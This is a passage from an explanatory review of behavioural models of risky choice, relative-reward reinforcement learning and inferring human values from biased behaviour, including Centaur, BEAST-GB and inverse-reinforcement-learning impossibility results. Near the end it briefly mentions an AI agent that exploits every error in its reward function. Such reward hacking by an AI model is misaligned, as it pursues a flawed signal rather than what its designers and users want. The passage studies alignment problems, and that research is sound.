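Researchers can also test a model on experiments other than those used to train it. Isaiah Andrews, Drew Fudenberg and colleagues did this with valuations of gambles from many earlier studies. They compared expected utility and prospect theory with general machine-learning methods such as random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. The machine-learning methods predicted better when the training and test data came from the same study, but the economic models predicted better when the test data came from a different study.

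An economic formula can be applied to cases outside the training data. Prospect theory uses the same curve at any amount, while a random forest trained on prizes of up to 50 dollars has learned nothing about prizes of 500 dollars. This helps only if the curve keeps its shape, which it did not for the large losses in Zurich. Still, these results suggest that the extra accuracy of a very flexible model can come partly from fitting details of one experiment.

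Plonsky, Apel and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning*, combined the two approaches. Their model, BEAST-GB, builds on BEAST, a behavioural theory that Ido Erev and colleagues published in 2017. BEAST assumes that people respond strongly to expected value but are also somewhat pessimistic, treat possible outcomes as closer to equally likely than they are, care whether a payoff is positive or negative, and try to avoid immediate regret. It represents these tendencies as different ways in which people mentally sample outcomes, and it has no utility curve or λ.

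Peterson and colleagues found that BEAST predicted choices13k best with little training data, but fell behind the unconstrained network as the data grew. BEAST-GB feeds BEAST's ideas into gradient boosting, a machine-learning method that combines many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. It won a 2018 competition for predicting risky choices. Plonsky and colleagues report that, on two large datasets, it also beat both dozens of behavioural models and neural networks trained on extensive data. It did better in new experimental settings than predictions extrapolated directly from data from other settings.

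So theory remained useful even where there was plenty of data and the theory was not enough on its own. The theory that helped was BEAST, not prospect theory. BEAST includes sensitivity to the sign of a payoff, which gives zero a special role, as a reference point does, but it doesn't assume that a loss weighs more than an equal gain. Good prediction on these datasets is therefore clearer evidence for some sensitivity to gains and losses than for any particular formula for it.

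### Centaur

Centaur, which Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025, is the most complex of these models. They took Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion parameters, and trained a small set of additional parameters on written transcripts of 160 psychology experiments. The transcripts covered more than 60,000 participants and 10 million choices, including those in choices13k. Centaur predicts a participant's next answer from the instructions and the participant's earlier answers.

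Binz and colleagues left some participants' data out of Centaur's training. Centaur predicted those participants' behaviour better than established psychological models did in nearly every experiment. It also did well when the researchers changed a task's cover story or structure, and on some tasks it had not been trained on. These tests matter more for a model this flexible than for a short formula.

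Critics doubt that Centaur predicts people's behavior for the right reasons. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found that it could recall up to 256 digits in a memory test where people usually manage about seven, and could produce reaction times of one millisecond. Wei Liu and Nai Ding removed the instructions from some tasks, or replaced them with an instruction to always give the same answer. Centaur often still predicted what people had done under the original instructions, which suggests that it relied more on patterns in the answers than on understanding the task.

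These criticisms limit where we can trust the model's predictions, though they do not make the predictions wrong. A pattern in old answers helps predict new choices only while new tasks produce the same pattern. This matters for questions about framing, where the goal is to learn how changing the instructions changes the choice.

Sebastian Musslick and colleagues also tested Centaur by having it act as a participant and generate a whole series of choices. Its behaviour diverged systematically from that of real people, even though it predicted their individual choices well. When Centaur predicts a person's eleventh choice, it can use that person's ten previous choices, and people often repeat themselves. Someone who has turned down ten risky bets will probably turn down the next one, whether they are loss averse, short of money or clicking the same button each time.

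## Learning experiments with people and simulated agents that use relative rewards

In most of the experiments above, people read the payoffs and probabilities before they chose. In daily life they usually have to learn what an option is worth by trying it, as a reinforcement-learning agent does. Psychologists study this kind of learning to find out whether people remember how much an option paid, or how much it paid compared with the alternatives.

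### Learning in one context and choosing in another

The usual task has a learning phase and a test. In *Reference-point centering and range-adaptation enhance human reinforcement learning* (Bavard, Lebreton and colleagues, 2018), 60 people chose repeatedly between two abstract symbols and had to learn by trial and error which was better. The symbols came in four fixed pairs. People could win 1 euro with one pair and 10 cents with another, and could lose the same amounts with the other two. In each pair, the better symbol gave the good outcome 75% of the time and the worse symbol 25%. In the test, every symbol was paired with every other, and people chose again without seeing the outcomes.

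The better symbol of the 10-cent pair paid 7.5 cents on average, and the worse symbol of the 1-euro pair paid 25 cents. Yet in the test, people chose the 7.5-cent symbol 71% of the times it appeared and the 25-cent symbol only 41%.

Bavard and colleagues explain this with a reward that mixes absolute and relative amounts:

$$r_{\text{mixed}}=\omega\,r_{\text{relative}}+(1-\omega)\,r$$

Here r is the outcome in euros. The relative reward is 1 for the better outcome of a pair and 0 for the worse one, regardless of the amounts. If ω is 0, the two symbols are worth 0.075 and 0.25, and the learner ranks them correctly. If ω is 1, they are worth 0.75 and 0.25. The order reverses once ω exceeds about 0.26. Molinaro and Collins (2023), in *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning*, fitted a model that is mathematically equivalent for this task and estimated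 an average ω of 0.55.

A utility curve could produce the same reversal if it flattened so quickly that 1 euro was worth little more than 10 cents. Bavard and colleagues tested such a model and found that it fitted the learning phase as well as the mixed reward did, but the test choices worse. A utility curve also cannot explain a preference for symbols that lose money over symbols that win it. Molinaro and Collins reanalysed an experiment by Gold and colleagues with 75 people, 47 of whom had schizophrenia or a related disorder. When people chose between the better symbol of a losing pair and the worse symbol of a winning pair, they took the winning symbol only 40% of the time.

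Relative coding also has the advantage that it can explain why people were as good at avoiding losses as at winning money in the learning phase. This is hard to explain if people record absolute amounts, because someone who avoids a loss receives nothing, which gives her little reason to repeat the choice. *Contextual influence on confidence judgments in human reinforcement learning* describes a solution in which the learner compares each outcome with the average for its context. If a pair of symbols has cost her an average of 50 cents per choice so far, receiving nothing counts as a gain of 50 cents.

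Better information does not remove the reversals. In a later experiment by Bavard's group, 800 people completed one of eight versions of the task, with rewards of 10 points in some pairs and 1 point in others. In the critical test choice, people picked a symbol averaging 2.5 points over one averaging 0.75 only 42% of the time. When Molinaro and Collins fitted their model to these data, ω was higher for people who had also seen what the rejected symbol would have yielded, and for people who had practised one pair at a time. Both conditions make it easier to tell which symbol is better within a pair, and relative coding preserves only that information.

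Other studies also found that people do not simply learn absolute amounts. *The functional form of value normalization in human reinforcement learning* reports six experiments in which a model that learned absolute values predicted choices worse, on average, than any model that rescaled the values. Most study participants come from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) countries. *Outcome context-dependence is not WEIRD* tested 561 people in several countries. In the learning phase, they chose correctly about 80% of the time, whether the better symbol was worth 5 points more or half a point more. Someone who learned absolute amounts should find the larger difference easier.

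### Goals as an alternative to rescaling

These results fit a theory called range adaptation, in which people rescale each reward r by the smallest and largest rewards available in its context:

$$r_{\text{range}}=\frac{r-r_{\min}}{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}$$

Molinaro and Collins propose instead that people aim to pick the best option available and feel an extra reward when they succeed. In their version of the mixed formula, the relative part is 1 if no available option was better than the chosen one and 0 otherwise. The two theories make similar predictions in most earlier experiments, so Molinaro and Collins designed an experiment where the predictions differ.

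Fifty people learned about two sets of three symbols, and in each set the symbols paid about 14, 50 and 86 points. They saw each full set 20 times. They also saw the middle symbol of set 1 with only the low symbol 20 times, and the middle symbol of set 2 with only the high symbol 20 times. Range adaptation gives both middle symbols a value of 0.5, since both sets run from 14 to 86. Under the goal theory, the middle symbol of set 1 should be worth more, because it was the best choice in half of its 40 appearances and the middle symbol of set 2 never was.

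When the test paired the two middle symbols, people chose the set 1 symbol 76% of the time. When asked to estimate payoffs on a scale from 0 to 100, they gave that symbol 56 and the other 39, although the actual payoffs were both about 50. Molinaro and Collins had preregistered these predictions, and they found the same results in another 55 people.

Range adaptation could also explain the preference for the middle symbol of set 1 if people treated each pair as its own context, because 50 is the maximum when the only payoffs are 14 and 50. Molinaro and Collins therefore ran a control in which the third symbol and its payoff stayed visible but people could not select it, and the preference remained. This makes the explanation less convincing, though people may still have ignored a symbol they couldn't choose.

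The evidence from other experiments is weaker. For the 60 people in the 2018 experiment, the model comparison slightly favoured range adaptation. *Implicit Counterfactual Effect in Partial Feedback Reinforcement Learning* also found that which of two equally good options people preferred depended on what each had been paired with during learning. About 65% showed this preference in their first test choice, but the effect was no longer statistically significant across all four repetitions.

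Recovering the original values requires different information under each theory. A researcher can undo a rescaling if she knows the smallest and largest payoffs in the context. To subtract a bonus for success, she would have to know what the person was trying to achieve, which could change with the instructions.

### Why a reward function might include a reference point

In 2007, the economists Luis Rayo and Gary Becker proposed an evolutionary explanation that treats evolution as a designer choosing a utility function to make an agent as fit as possible. Their argument depends on two limits, which Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022) describe in *The pursuit of happiness*. The agent's happiness has a fixed minimum and maximum, and the agent cannot tell apart two options that would make it almost equally happy.

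Suppose an agent's happiness runs from 0 to 100 and the agent notices only differences of at least 1. If the scale covers incomes from 0 to 100,000 dollars evenly, the agent cannot notice a difference of less than 1,000 dollars. If all its present options lie between 40,000 and 42,000 dollars, most of the scale is wasted. Fitting the whole scale into that range would let the agent notice differences of 20 dollars, but the scale would then have to move when the agent's circumstances changed. The agent's recent income and the income of its peers are good clues to where its next options will lie. An agent that used them to set its scale would get used to good fortune and compare itself with others.

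This explains why a reference point might exist and why it would move, but by itself it does not explain why a loss would weigh more than an equal gain.

Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis, Andrew Barto and Jonathan Sorg asked a broader question in papers from 2009 and 2010. If a designer wants an agent to achieve one thing, should the agent's reward function score that thing alone? They wrote the designer's problem as

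$$R^*=\arg\max_R\ \mathbb{E}\big[F(h)\mid \text{the agent learns from } R\big]$$

where h is the agent's whole history, F is the designer's score for it, and the average runs over the environments the agent may face. In one of their simulations, an agent could eat only when it was not thirsty, and the designer's score counted only the time it spent not hungry. The best reward functions also penalised thirst, because this helped the agent learn to drink before looking for food. An agent with unlimited time and computing power would not need such help. In this framework, a more complex reward function can compensate for a limited learner.

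### Simulated agents with expectations and aspirations

Dubey and colleagues applied this framework to habituation and comparison. Their agents moved around a grid looking for food and learned from the reward

$$f=w_1\,r+w_2\,\big(r-Q(s,a)\big)+w_3\,(r-\rho)$$

Here r is the designer's reward, which is 1 on the food, −1 on poison and 0 everywhere else. Q(s, a) is the agent's estimate of the reward that will follow from action a in state s, so the second term falls as the agent comes to expect more. The third term compares r with a fixed aspiration level ρ. Dubey and colleagues tried more than a thousand combinations of weights and various aspiration levels, and scored every agent by the designer's reward alone. The best agents of each kind earned these averages on a 7 × 7 grid.

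| What the agent learns from | Food stays in place (2,500 steps) | Food moves every 1,250 steps (5,000 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Designer's reward | 1,322 | 840 |
| Reward compared with expectation | 1,447 | 1,483 |
| Reward compared with aspiration | 2,097 | 2,669 |
| Both comparisons | 2,067 | 2,846 |

The aspiration level helps because it makes the agent explore. All estimates start at zero. An agent with an aspiration of 0.95 receives −0.95 on an empty square, so visited squares soon look worse than unvisited ones. Without an aspiration level, a visited empty square looks the same as a new one, so the agent wanders until it finds the food by chance.

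Programmers have long produced similar exploration by giving untried actions a high starting value, a method called optimistic initialisation. Dubey and colleagues report that comparison cannot be reduced to this method. But under their learning rule, the two are equivalent if the aspiration level is fixed, there is no expectation term, and the starting value is high enough. Subtracting the aspiration level ρ from every reward lowers every long-run value by ρ/(1−γ), where γ is the discount factor. This reduction is 95 when ρ is 0.95 and γ is 0.99, so an agent that learns from the plain reward and starts every estimate at 95 would make the same choices as the comparing agent.

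The expectation term can also be replaced by other changes to the learner. Setting its weight w₂ to 0.1, the best value for the agent with both comparisons when the food moved, has the same effect as lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.9, rescaling the rewards and slightly raising the learning rate. The agent then values the distant future less and leaves an empty feeding place sooner. Dubey and colleagues kept the discount factor fixed and acknowledge that they did not study in detail how it interacts with expectations. Their simulations show that comparison and habituation can help a simple learner, but other changes to the learner would help in the same way.

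Relative rewards also had drawbacks in the simulations. If happiness is the reward an agent receives, as Dubey and colleagues assume for the sake of argument, the successful agents were often unhappy. In one simulation, agents chose among ten options whose payoffs kept drifting. The best agent had an aspiration level that rose at every step. It earned 34,609 points, compared with 32,220 for an agent without an aspiration level, but the reward it felt kept falling. When ten options were almost equally good, comparison made the agents less happy without improving their choices.

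The comparing agent behaves identically to an agent with optimistic initialisation, but their rewards differ. On a grid without poison, the comparing agent receives −0.95 at every step without food, while the optimistic agent never receives less than zero. The faster learning therefore doesn't require dissatisfaction, and an observer could not tell from behaviour which agent was dissatisfied.

The best aspiration level also depended on the environment. It was 0.9 when the agent could stay on the food, but 0.05 when eating sent it to a random square. On a larger grid, the best level for an agent that only compared rewards with its aspiration level was 0.001, and even then the agent sometimes learned a needlessly long route to the food. In a simplified version of this grid, eating returned the agent to its starting area. The agent had visited this area so often that it valued it very negatively.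 Adding the expectation term prevented the problem.

When the reward distributions of ten options stayed fixed, a standard algorithm that favours the options it has tried least earned 4,876 points, while the best agent with a changing aspiration level earned 4,796. Comparing rewards with an aspiration level is therefore a simple way to explore, but not always the best. Dubey and colleagues caution against generalising from grids and ten-option games to human life.

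### Agents trained to maximise a prospect-theory value

The agents above use reference points to learn faster. In *Cumulative Prospect Theory Meets Reinforcement Learning*, Prashanth, Jie and colleagues (2015) instead describe an agent that maximises the cumulative prospect theory value of its total reward. They present their work as the first to combine prospect theory with reinforcement learning. They wanted agents to serve people according to how people value outcomes, and their main example was a traffic-light controller that should satisfy travellers who dislike delays.

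Ordinary reinforcement learning relies on the Bellman equation, which splits the value of a situation into the next reward and the expected value of what follows. Probability weighting makes this split impossible, because the weight of an outcome depends on its rank among all possible totals. The agent therefore has to estimate the whole distribution of totals. Prashanth and colleagues do this by running a policy many times and sorting the results. Halving the error of an ordinary average takes about four times as many runs. In their guarantee for the 1992 weighting curve, with γ at 0.61, the factor is about ten, because the curve is extremely steep near 0 and 1.

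The best policy may also need to choose actions at random. Suppose one action gives a 50% chance of $50, another gives a 10% chance of $100, and value is proportional to money. With the 1992 weights, the actions are worth 21.0 and 18.6. An agent that chooses between them by flipping a fair coin has a 5% chance of $100 and a 25% chance of $50, which is worth 22.5. The flip halves the chance of the larger prize, but the weight of that prize falls only from 0.19 to 0.13. Under expected utility, the flip would be worth the average of the two actions, so it could not be worth more than the better one.

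The best overall plan works only if the agent sticks to it. If the coin selects the 10% gamble, the formula then ranks the other action above the planned one, so an agent that reconsidered would switch.

The agent needs to remember its past earnings because the reference point applies to its total reward. With λ at 2.25, a reference point of zero and no probability weighting, an agent that has earned nothing refuses the earlier coin flip that wins 110 dollars or loses 100. An agent that is already 500 dollars ahead accepts, because even a loss would leave it with a gain overall. *Policy Gradients for Cumulative Prospect Theory in Reinforcement Learning* (Lepel and Barakat, 2024) proves that when the state and action determine each reward, it is enough for the agent to know the current state, the time and the total so far, rather than its full history. An expected-utility maximiser with exponential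 utility can ignore its past earnings, but the paper also shows that this is no longer guaranteed once the agent weights probabilities.

Prashanth and colleagues train their agent by changing all the policy's settings slightly at random and checking whether the estimated value rises. Lepel and Barakat derive a more direct method by modifying a standard policy-gradient algorithm, which makes the actions in each run more likely in proportion to the run's total reward. They replace that total with a score that depends on how rare the total is. With the 1992 curve and value again proportional to money, a dollar that only 5% of runs reach adds about 1.4 to the score, and a dollar that half of them reach adds about 0.5. On grids of increasing size, this method worked better than random changes did.

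The algorithm is only guaranteed to approach a policy that no small change would improve, which may not be the best one. The proof also assumes that the steep ends of the weighting curve have been trimmed. In 2025, Pachal and colleagues published a method that needs fewer runs for related goals. These goals reweight probabilities but do not value gains and losses separately.

In a test with simple gambles, Lepel and Barakat's agent chose a sure 2 over an even chance of 5 or nothing, but preferred an even chance of losing 5 to a sure loss of 2. An agent with a standard risk-averse utility took the sure option both times. Lepel and Barakat attribute their agent's choices to prospect theory's combination of features, but the exponent of 0.6 in their value function is enough to produce them. It makes a gain of 5 worth only about 1.7 times as much as a gain of 2, so an even chance of 5 is worth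 less than the sure 2 even without probability weighting. For losses, the same exponent makes the gamble less bad than the sure loss. As in Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 problems, loss aversion does not affect the choices.

### Reward signals and the values people hold

Both kinds of simulation use the reward function to represent what the agent values. People may be more complicated. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, holds that the human brain has a built-in reward function, which makes pain bad and eating when hungry good, and a learned value function, which estimates how good a plan would be. In *Reward Function Design*, he points out that someone considering a new plan has to rely on the learned estimate, because the plan has not yet produced any reward.

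Byrnes gives the example of a highly addictive drug. Taking it would produce a strong reward, yet many people avoid trying it because they don't want to become addicted. Some people change the reward itself, as when a person addicted to opioids takes naltrexone, which blocks the drugs' effect. Byrnes concludes that the value function can override the reward function.

The person who avoids the drug in Byrnes's example could be predicting her rewards correctly. A value function is supposed to predict all future reward, and addiction may bring enough misery to outweigh the pleasure. Byrnes's conclusion requires a case in which the drug would increase her total reward and she would still refuse it. Such cases seem possible, but his example isn't clearly one.

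He also argues that learning keeps pulling the value function towards the reward function. In an AI system, too much learning produces an agent that exploits every error in its reward function. If learning stops early, the agent's desires depend on the order of its experiences. He offers no general solution to these problems.

In *AI Alignment and Human Reward* (2021), the philosopher Patrick Butlin considered whether AI systems should promote what human reward functions favour. He distinguished reward functions from desires and preferences. He found some reason to think that promoting what reward functions favour would help people live well, but also considerable uncertainty, because psychologists have not settled how human reward works.

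In the symbol experiments, someone who prefers the 7.5-cent symbol to the 25-cent one is probably making a mistake rather than valuing small sums over large ones. She would presumably switch if the researchers showed her the average payoffs. But asking her what each symbol pays might not reveal the mistake, because people's estimates in Molinaro and Collins's experiment were wrong in the same direction as their choices.

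## Inferring what people value from biased choices

An assistant could learn to predict people's choices in the symbol experiments, but to choose well for them it would also need to know which choices were mistakes. Reward inference means working out what someone values from what they do. In its main form, inverse reinforcement learning, an algorithm observes behaviour and searches for a reward function that would explain it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in 2000. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they wanted both to model how people and animals learn and to give artificial agents reward functions that lead to successful behaviour.

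Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, point out that the inferred reward function does not always have to be right. If an engineer only wants a robot to copy an expert, any reward function that produces the expert's behaviour is good enough. But if the aim is to learn what a person wants, the reward function has to match her actual preferences, and biases such as loss aversion become a serious problem.

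### Values and planning

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward function into a policy:

$$\pi=p(R)$$

The planner p covers everything about how a person gets from values to actions, including haste, bad arithmetic and random slips. An observer sees only the policy π and has to split it into the planner p and the reward function R.

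Loss aversion could belong to either part. Suppose a person whose λ is 2.25 is offered the coin flip that wins 110 dollars or loses 100. If she values money in proportion to its amount and does not distort probabilities, the flip is worth ½ × 110 − ½ × 2.25 × 100 = −57.5 to her, so she refuses it. An assistant that will make such choices for her has to decide whether her refusal reflects her values or a bias.

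If the extra weight on losses is an error, it belongs to the planner, and she values dollars. The flip gains 5 dollars on average, so the assistant should accept it. It should also accept 100 such flips, which gain 500 dollars on average.

If the extra weight is part of what she values, the assistant also needs to know what she counts as a loss. She may care only about whether she is ahead or behind when all the bets are settled. After 100 flips with W wins, her total is 210W − 10,000 dollars. She ends up behind if she wins 47 times or fewer, which has a chance of about 31%. Counting every other result as zero, her average loss is about 216 dollars, and λ adds a further 1.25 for each of those dollars. The 100 flips are therefore worth

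$$500-1.25\times 216\approx +230$$

and the assistant should accept them, though it should refuse a single flip. But she may instead feel each loss as it happens. Then every flip is worth −57.5, all 100 are worth −5,750, and the assistant should refuse them too.

| What the extra weight on losses is | One flip | 100 flips |
|---|---|---|
| An error | Accept | Accept |
| A value, counted on the total | Refuse | Accept |
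| A value, counted flip by flip | Refuse | Refuse |

The assistant could learn more by offering her all 100 flips as a package. If she accepts, she probably counts the total, and if she refuses, she probably counts each flip. Neither answer shows whether the extra weight she gives losses is a mistake. Someone who dreads every loss and someone who wrongly exaggerates every loss would both refuse the package, but an assistant should refuse it for the first and accept it for the second. Choosing between these interpretations is partly an ethical question.

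Counting the total also raises a practical difficulty. If the flips arrive one a day, an assistant that considers each day separately will refuse them all, even though she would have wanted the full set. With these numbers, a series becomes worth accepting at about 46 flips. The assistant would therefore need to know how long she waits before adding up her gains and losses, which cannot be inferred from λ.

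### Why behaviour does not fix the split

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function can explain any policy. Their proof pairs an arbitrary reward function R with a planner p that produces the observed policy π whatever reward function it is given. Then p(R) = π, so the pair fits the behaviour perfectly.

Researchers already knew that observers cannot fully determine an agent's rewards from its behaviour, but the older problems are milder. An observer cannot infer the scale of the rewards, but that scale is arbitrary, as it is for utilities. Watching a rational agent in many environments can remove much of the remaining doubt. This does not work for an agent that may be irrational, because its planner could ignore the reward function in every environment. The proof assumes the observer already knows the person's full policy, so observing more of her behaviour would not help.

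Making an algorithm prefer simple explanations would not necessarily rule out silly ones, such as a planner that ignores its reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and by this measure some absurd explanations are very simple. Here are three for the person who refuses the coin flip.

- She values nothing at all, and her planner makes her refuse anyway.
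- She values refusing for its own sake, and her planner picks whatever gives the highest immediate reward.
- She hates refusing, and her planner always picks whatever gives the lowest immediate reward.

To see why these explanations are simple, start from any pair (p, R) that fits the policy. A short program can apply p to R and obtain the policy. A few more lines can turn the policy into any of the absurd pairs, for instance by assigning a reward of 1 to every action she takes and 0 to every other. So for every pair that fits,

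$$K(\text{absurd pair})\le K(p,R)+c$$

where K is the length of the shortest program and c is the length of the extra lines. In particular, the absurd pairs are at most c longer than the simplest explanation that exists.

Favouring simple explanations also fails to separate a sensible explanation from its opposite. Suppose the sign of every reward is reversed, and the planner reverses the signs back before using them. The predicted behaviour is the same, and the program is barely longer. But an assistant that maximised the reversed rewards would do the worst possible thing for the person whose choices it learned from.

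Program length depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that the few basic operations in their proof be short. They also conjecture, but do not prove, that the sensible explanation is much longer than the absurd ones. They argue that a sensible explanation has to specify the size of every bias. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The explanation would have to include that difference. Even if the conjecture is false, the sensible explanation would only tie with the absurd ones for simplicity.

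An assistant cannot avoid the problem by acting cautiously. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a 2017 result by Tom Everitt and colleagues about regret, which is how far a policy falls short of the best one. Whatever the assistant does, some reward function makes its regret at least half as large as the worst regret possible. This result treats every reward function as possible, including absurd ones, so it shows what can happen without assumptions, not what a sensible assistant should expect.

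People often agree when they judge one another's mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. The comprehension checks that Bernheim and colleagues used in their gambling experiments rely on such an assumption. A researcher who trusts choices only from people who could fill in the payoff table assumes that misunderstanding distinguishes mistakes from preferences. This assumption is reasonable, but the choices alone cannot establish it.

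Armstrong later argued that a normative assumption can be far simpler than the reward function it picks out. His example is a program that searches an agent's source code for a component that gives each history a number and another that uses those numbers to choose actions. It then reports the first component as the agent's reward function. Even a short program could extract a very complicated reward function this way. But it would fail on many agents, and in a human brain it would find no such components and report a reward of zero everywhere. The example shows that the missing assumptions may be short, but it doesn't supply any that work for people. The program also uses information about the agent's internal workings, which the impossibility proof excludes.

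### Learning the bias from examples

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) used simulations to test whether modest assumptions are enough in practice. They give the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. If an algorithm attributes this to random error, it cannot detect that she underestimated the work. One that assumes she overvalues immediate rewards may infer that she enjoys writing through the night.

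The simulated demonstrators moved around 14 × 14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some planned perfectly. Others looked only a few steps ahead, gave too much weight to immediate rewards, or misjudged the chance that a move would go wrong. Each kind also had a version that made random errors, which brought the total to 12. A neural network had to learn from 8,000 examples how each kind of demonstrator planned.

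Shah and colleagues tried two ways around the impossibility result. In one, they gave the network the true rewards for 7,000 of the examples and had it infer the rest. In the other, they gave it no rewards but first trained it to imitate a perfect planner, which assumes that demonstrators are close to rational. They then computed the best behaviour for the inferred rewards and measured how much true reward it earned.

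| How the network modelled the demonstrators | Average share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Assumed perfect planning | 67.0% |
| Assumed softmax | 79.7% |
| Learned, with 7,000 known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learned, starting from a perfect planner | 86.4% |
| Learned, with neither kind of help | 2.6% |

The bottom row illustrates the impossibility result. The network that learned without help predicted the demonstrators' moves better. When the demonstrators planned perfectly, it predicted 72.4% of their moves on grids with new walls, compared with 63.6% for the network that started from a perfect planner. Its planner and rewards together matched the behaviour, but the rewards had almost nothing to do with what the demonstrators wanted. High accuracy on a dataset such as choices13k is therefore poor evidence that a model has found what people value.

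The drawback of learning a planner was that the network could plan only approximately. When an exact planning algorithm replaced the network, the rewards inferred from demonstrators that planned perfectly earned 98.1% of the maximum, compared with about 87% and 86% for the two learned planners. Shah and colleagues conclude that approximate planning reduced performance more than learning the biases improved it. But this depends on the demonstrators making no random errors. With noisy demonstrators in place of perfect ones, the exact algorithm's share fell to 8.7%, and its average over all 12 kinds of demonstrator was only 71.9%. In these grids, ignoring noise often did far more damage than ignoring a bias. The experiments included no loss-averse or human demonstrators.

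### Biases that reveal more than rationality

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that a bias can make a person's values easier to infer if the inference algorithm has an exact model of the bias. They simulated biased people by changing parts of the Bellman equation, such as the discount factor or the probabilities of what happens next. The main test used 20 small random environments and 64 possible reward functions. The algorithm assigned a probability to each reward function based on up to 30 steps of behaviour.

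Almost every bias, at some strength, led the algorithm to give the true reward function a higher probability than perfectly rational behaviour did. Chan and colleagues explain this with the example of a driver who has to merge into traffic. A driver who plans far ahead merges the same way whether or not she cares about speed, but a short-sighted driver who wants speed starts to overtake on the wrong side, which reveals her preference. In their driving simulation, with four possible reward functions, a driver who planned three steps ahead revealed about half the information needed to identify the right one, while a driver who planned seven steps ahead revealed less than 1%.

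Loss aversion was the exception. Chan and colleagues replaced each reward r with

$$f(r)=\begin{cases}\log(1+r) & r\ge 0\\ -c\,\log(1+|r|) & r<0\end{cases}$$

where c plays the part of λ. No value of c beat rational behaviour. One likely reason is that a person with this bias still plans perfectly, only for the rewards f(r) instead of r, so her behaviour need not vary any more with her values than a rational person's does.

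The same fact makes choices hard to interpret. A rational person who valued outcomes at f(r) would behave identically, so c could be a bias or a value. In the simulation, c is a bias because Chan and colleagues defined r as the true reward. Their formula also applies to each step separately, so a person who follows it would refuse the 100 coin flips as well as the single one.

A person's bias helps an algorithm infer what she values only if the algorithm models the bias correctly. Chan and colleagues found that treating a biased person as noisily rational could be worse than ignoring her behaviour. To see how this can happen in the coin flip example, suppose an algorithm initially assigns equal probability to a person wanting money and wanting to get rid of it, and models her choices as softmax with β at 0.1 per dollar. Under this model, she would refuse the flip 38% of the time if she wants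 money and 62% of the time if she wants to get rid of it. After ten refusals, the algorithm assigns less than a 1% probability to her wanting money.

An approximate model of the bias was often enough to avoid such failures. When the algorithm modelled the right type of bias at the wrong strength, it usually still did much better than one that assumed noisy rationality. It also did better when it modelled one kind of short-sightedness as another. If this carries over to people, an assistant could benefit from modelling loss aversion even with a rough estimate of λ, provided it is right about whether loss aversion is a bias.

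### How wrong the model of a person can be

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that, in the worst case, an arbitrarily small error in the model of a person's behaviour can make her inferred reward badly wrong. The result applies when actions can vary continuously, as with a steering wheel. In the proof, the person's behaviour differs slightly from the model at exactly the actions that the algorithm observed, which Hong and colleagues consider unlikely to happen by chance.

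They also prove a reassuring result. Let θ\* be the numbers that define the person's true reward function and θ̃ the algorithm's estimate. Under certain conditions,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2\le\frac{2}{c}\times\text{model error}$$

Model error is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the predicted choice probabilities are from the true ones. Predicting that someone accepts a bet 40% of the time when she accepts it 50% of the time gives an error of about 0.02. The constant c measures how sharply choices distinguish one reward function from another. If c is 1, an error of 0.02 limits the average squared error in the reward to 0.04. If c is 0.01, the limit is 4, which is useless for a number known to lie between 0 and 1. The constant could well be this small, since someone with a λ of 2.25 and someone with a λ of 3 may both refuse nearly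 every flip, making them hard to tell apart by their choices.

The main condition is strong log-concavity, which roughly means that if raising a reward makes an action less likely, raising it further must not make the action more likely again. For example, someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla should not switch to vanilla because the chocolate improves. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem that violates the condition, but in their simulations with common biases, better models of the person led to better estimates of her rewards.

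Hong and colleagues also tested real behaviour with Lunar Lander, a game in which ten people tried to land a spacecraft on a pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a network to imitate the players and had an algorithm infer the pad's position from the network's behaviour. The algorithm's estimates improved as its model of the player moved from a near-perfect pilot towards the imitation. This is encouraging because nobody designed the players' bias. But the algorithm had to infer only one number, and the researchers knew the right answer, which nobody does for a value such as how much a person minds losing 100 dollars.

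In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) considered almost any reward function, not just those described by a few parameters. They worked out exactly which wrong assumptions an algorithm can make about how a person chooses and still infer a reward function equivalent to that person's.

| Assumed model of the person | To rank all policies correctly | To identify the best policies |
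|---|---|---|
| Perfect planning | Impossible even with a correct model | No error allowed |
| Softmax | Only β may be wrong | Her most likely action must always be the best one |

The softmax model therefore tolerates a lot of random error, but not a bias that changes which action is most likely. Suppose a person refuses the coin flip nine times out of ten. If she values only dollars, her most likely action is the wrong one, and the algorithm has no guarantee. If she values losses at 2.25 times gains, refusing is right for her, and the guarantee can hold. So the guarantee can hold only if loss aversion belongs to the reward function, which is what the algorithm was supposed to find out.

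Skalse and Abate also prove that none of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount factor or a wrong account of how actions affect the environment. These proofs count any disagreement about the best policies as a failure, so a slightly wrong discount factor might cause only slight mistakes. Their 2024 paper measures the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that they rank all policies in the same order. It finds that a very mild error in the model can cause a very large error in the inferred reward.

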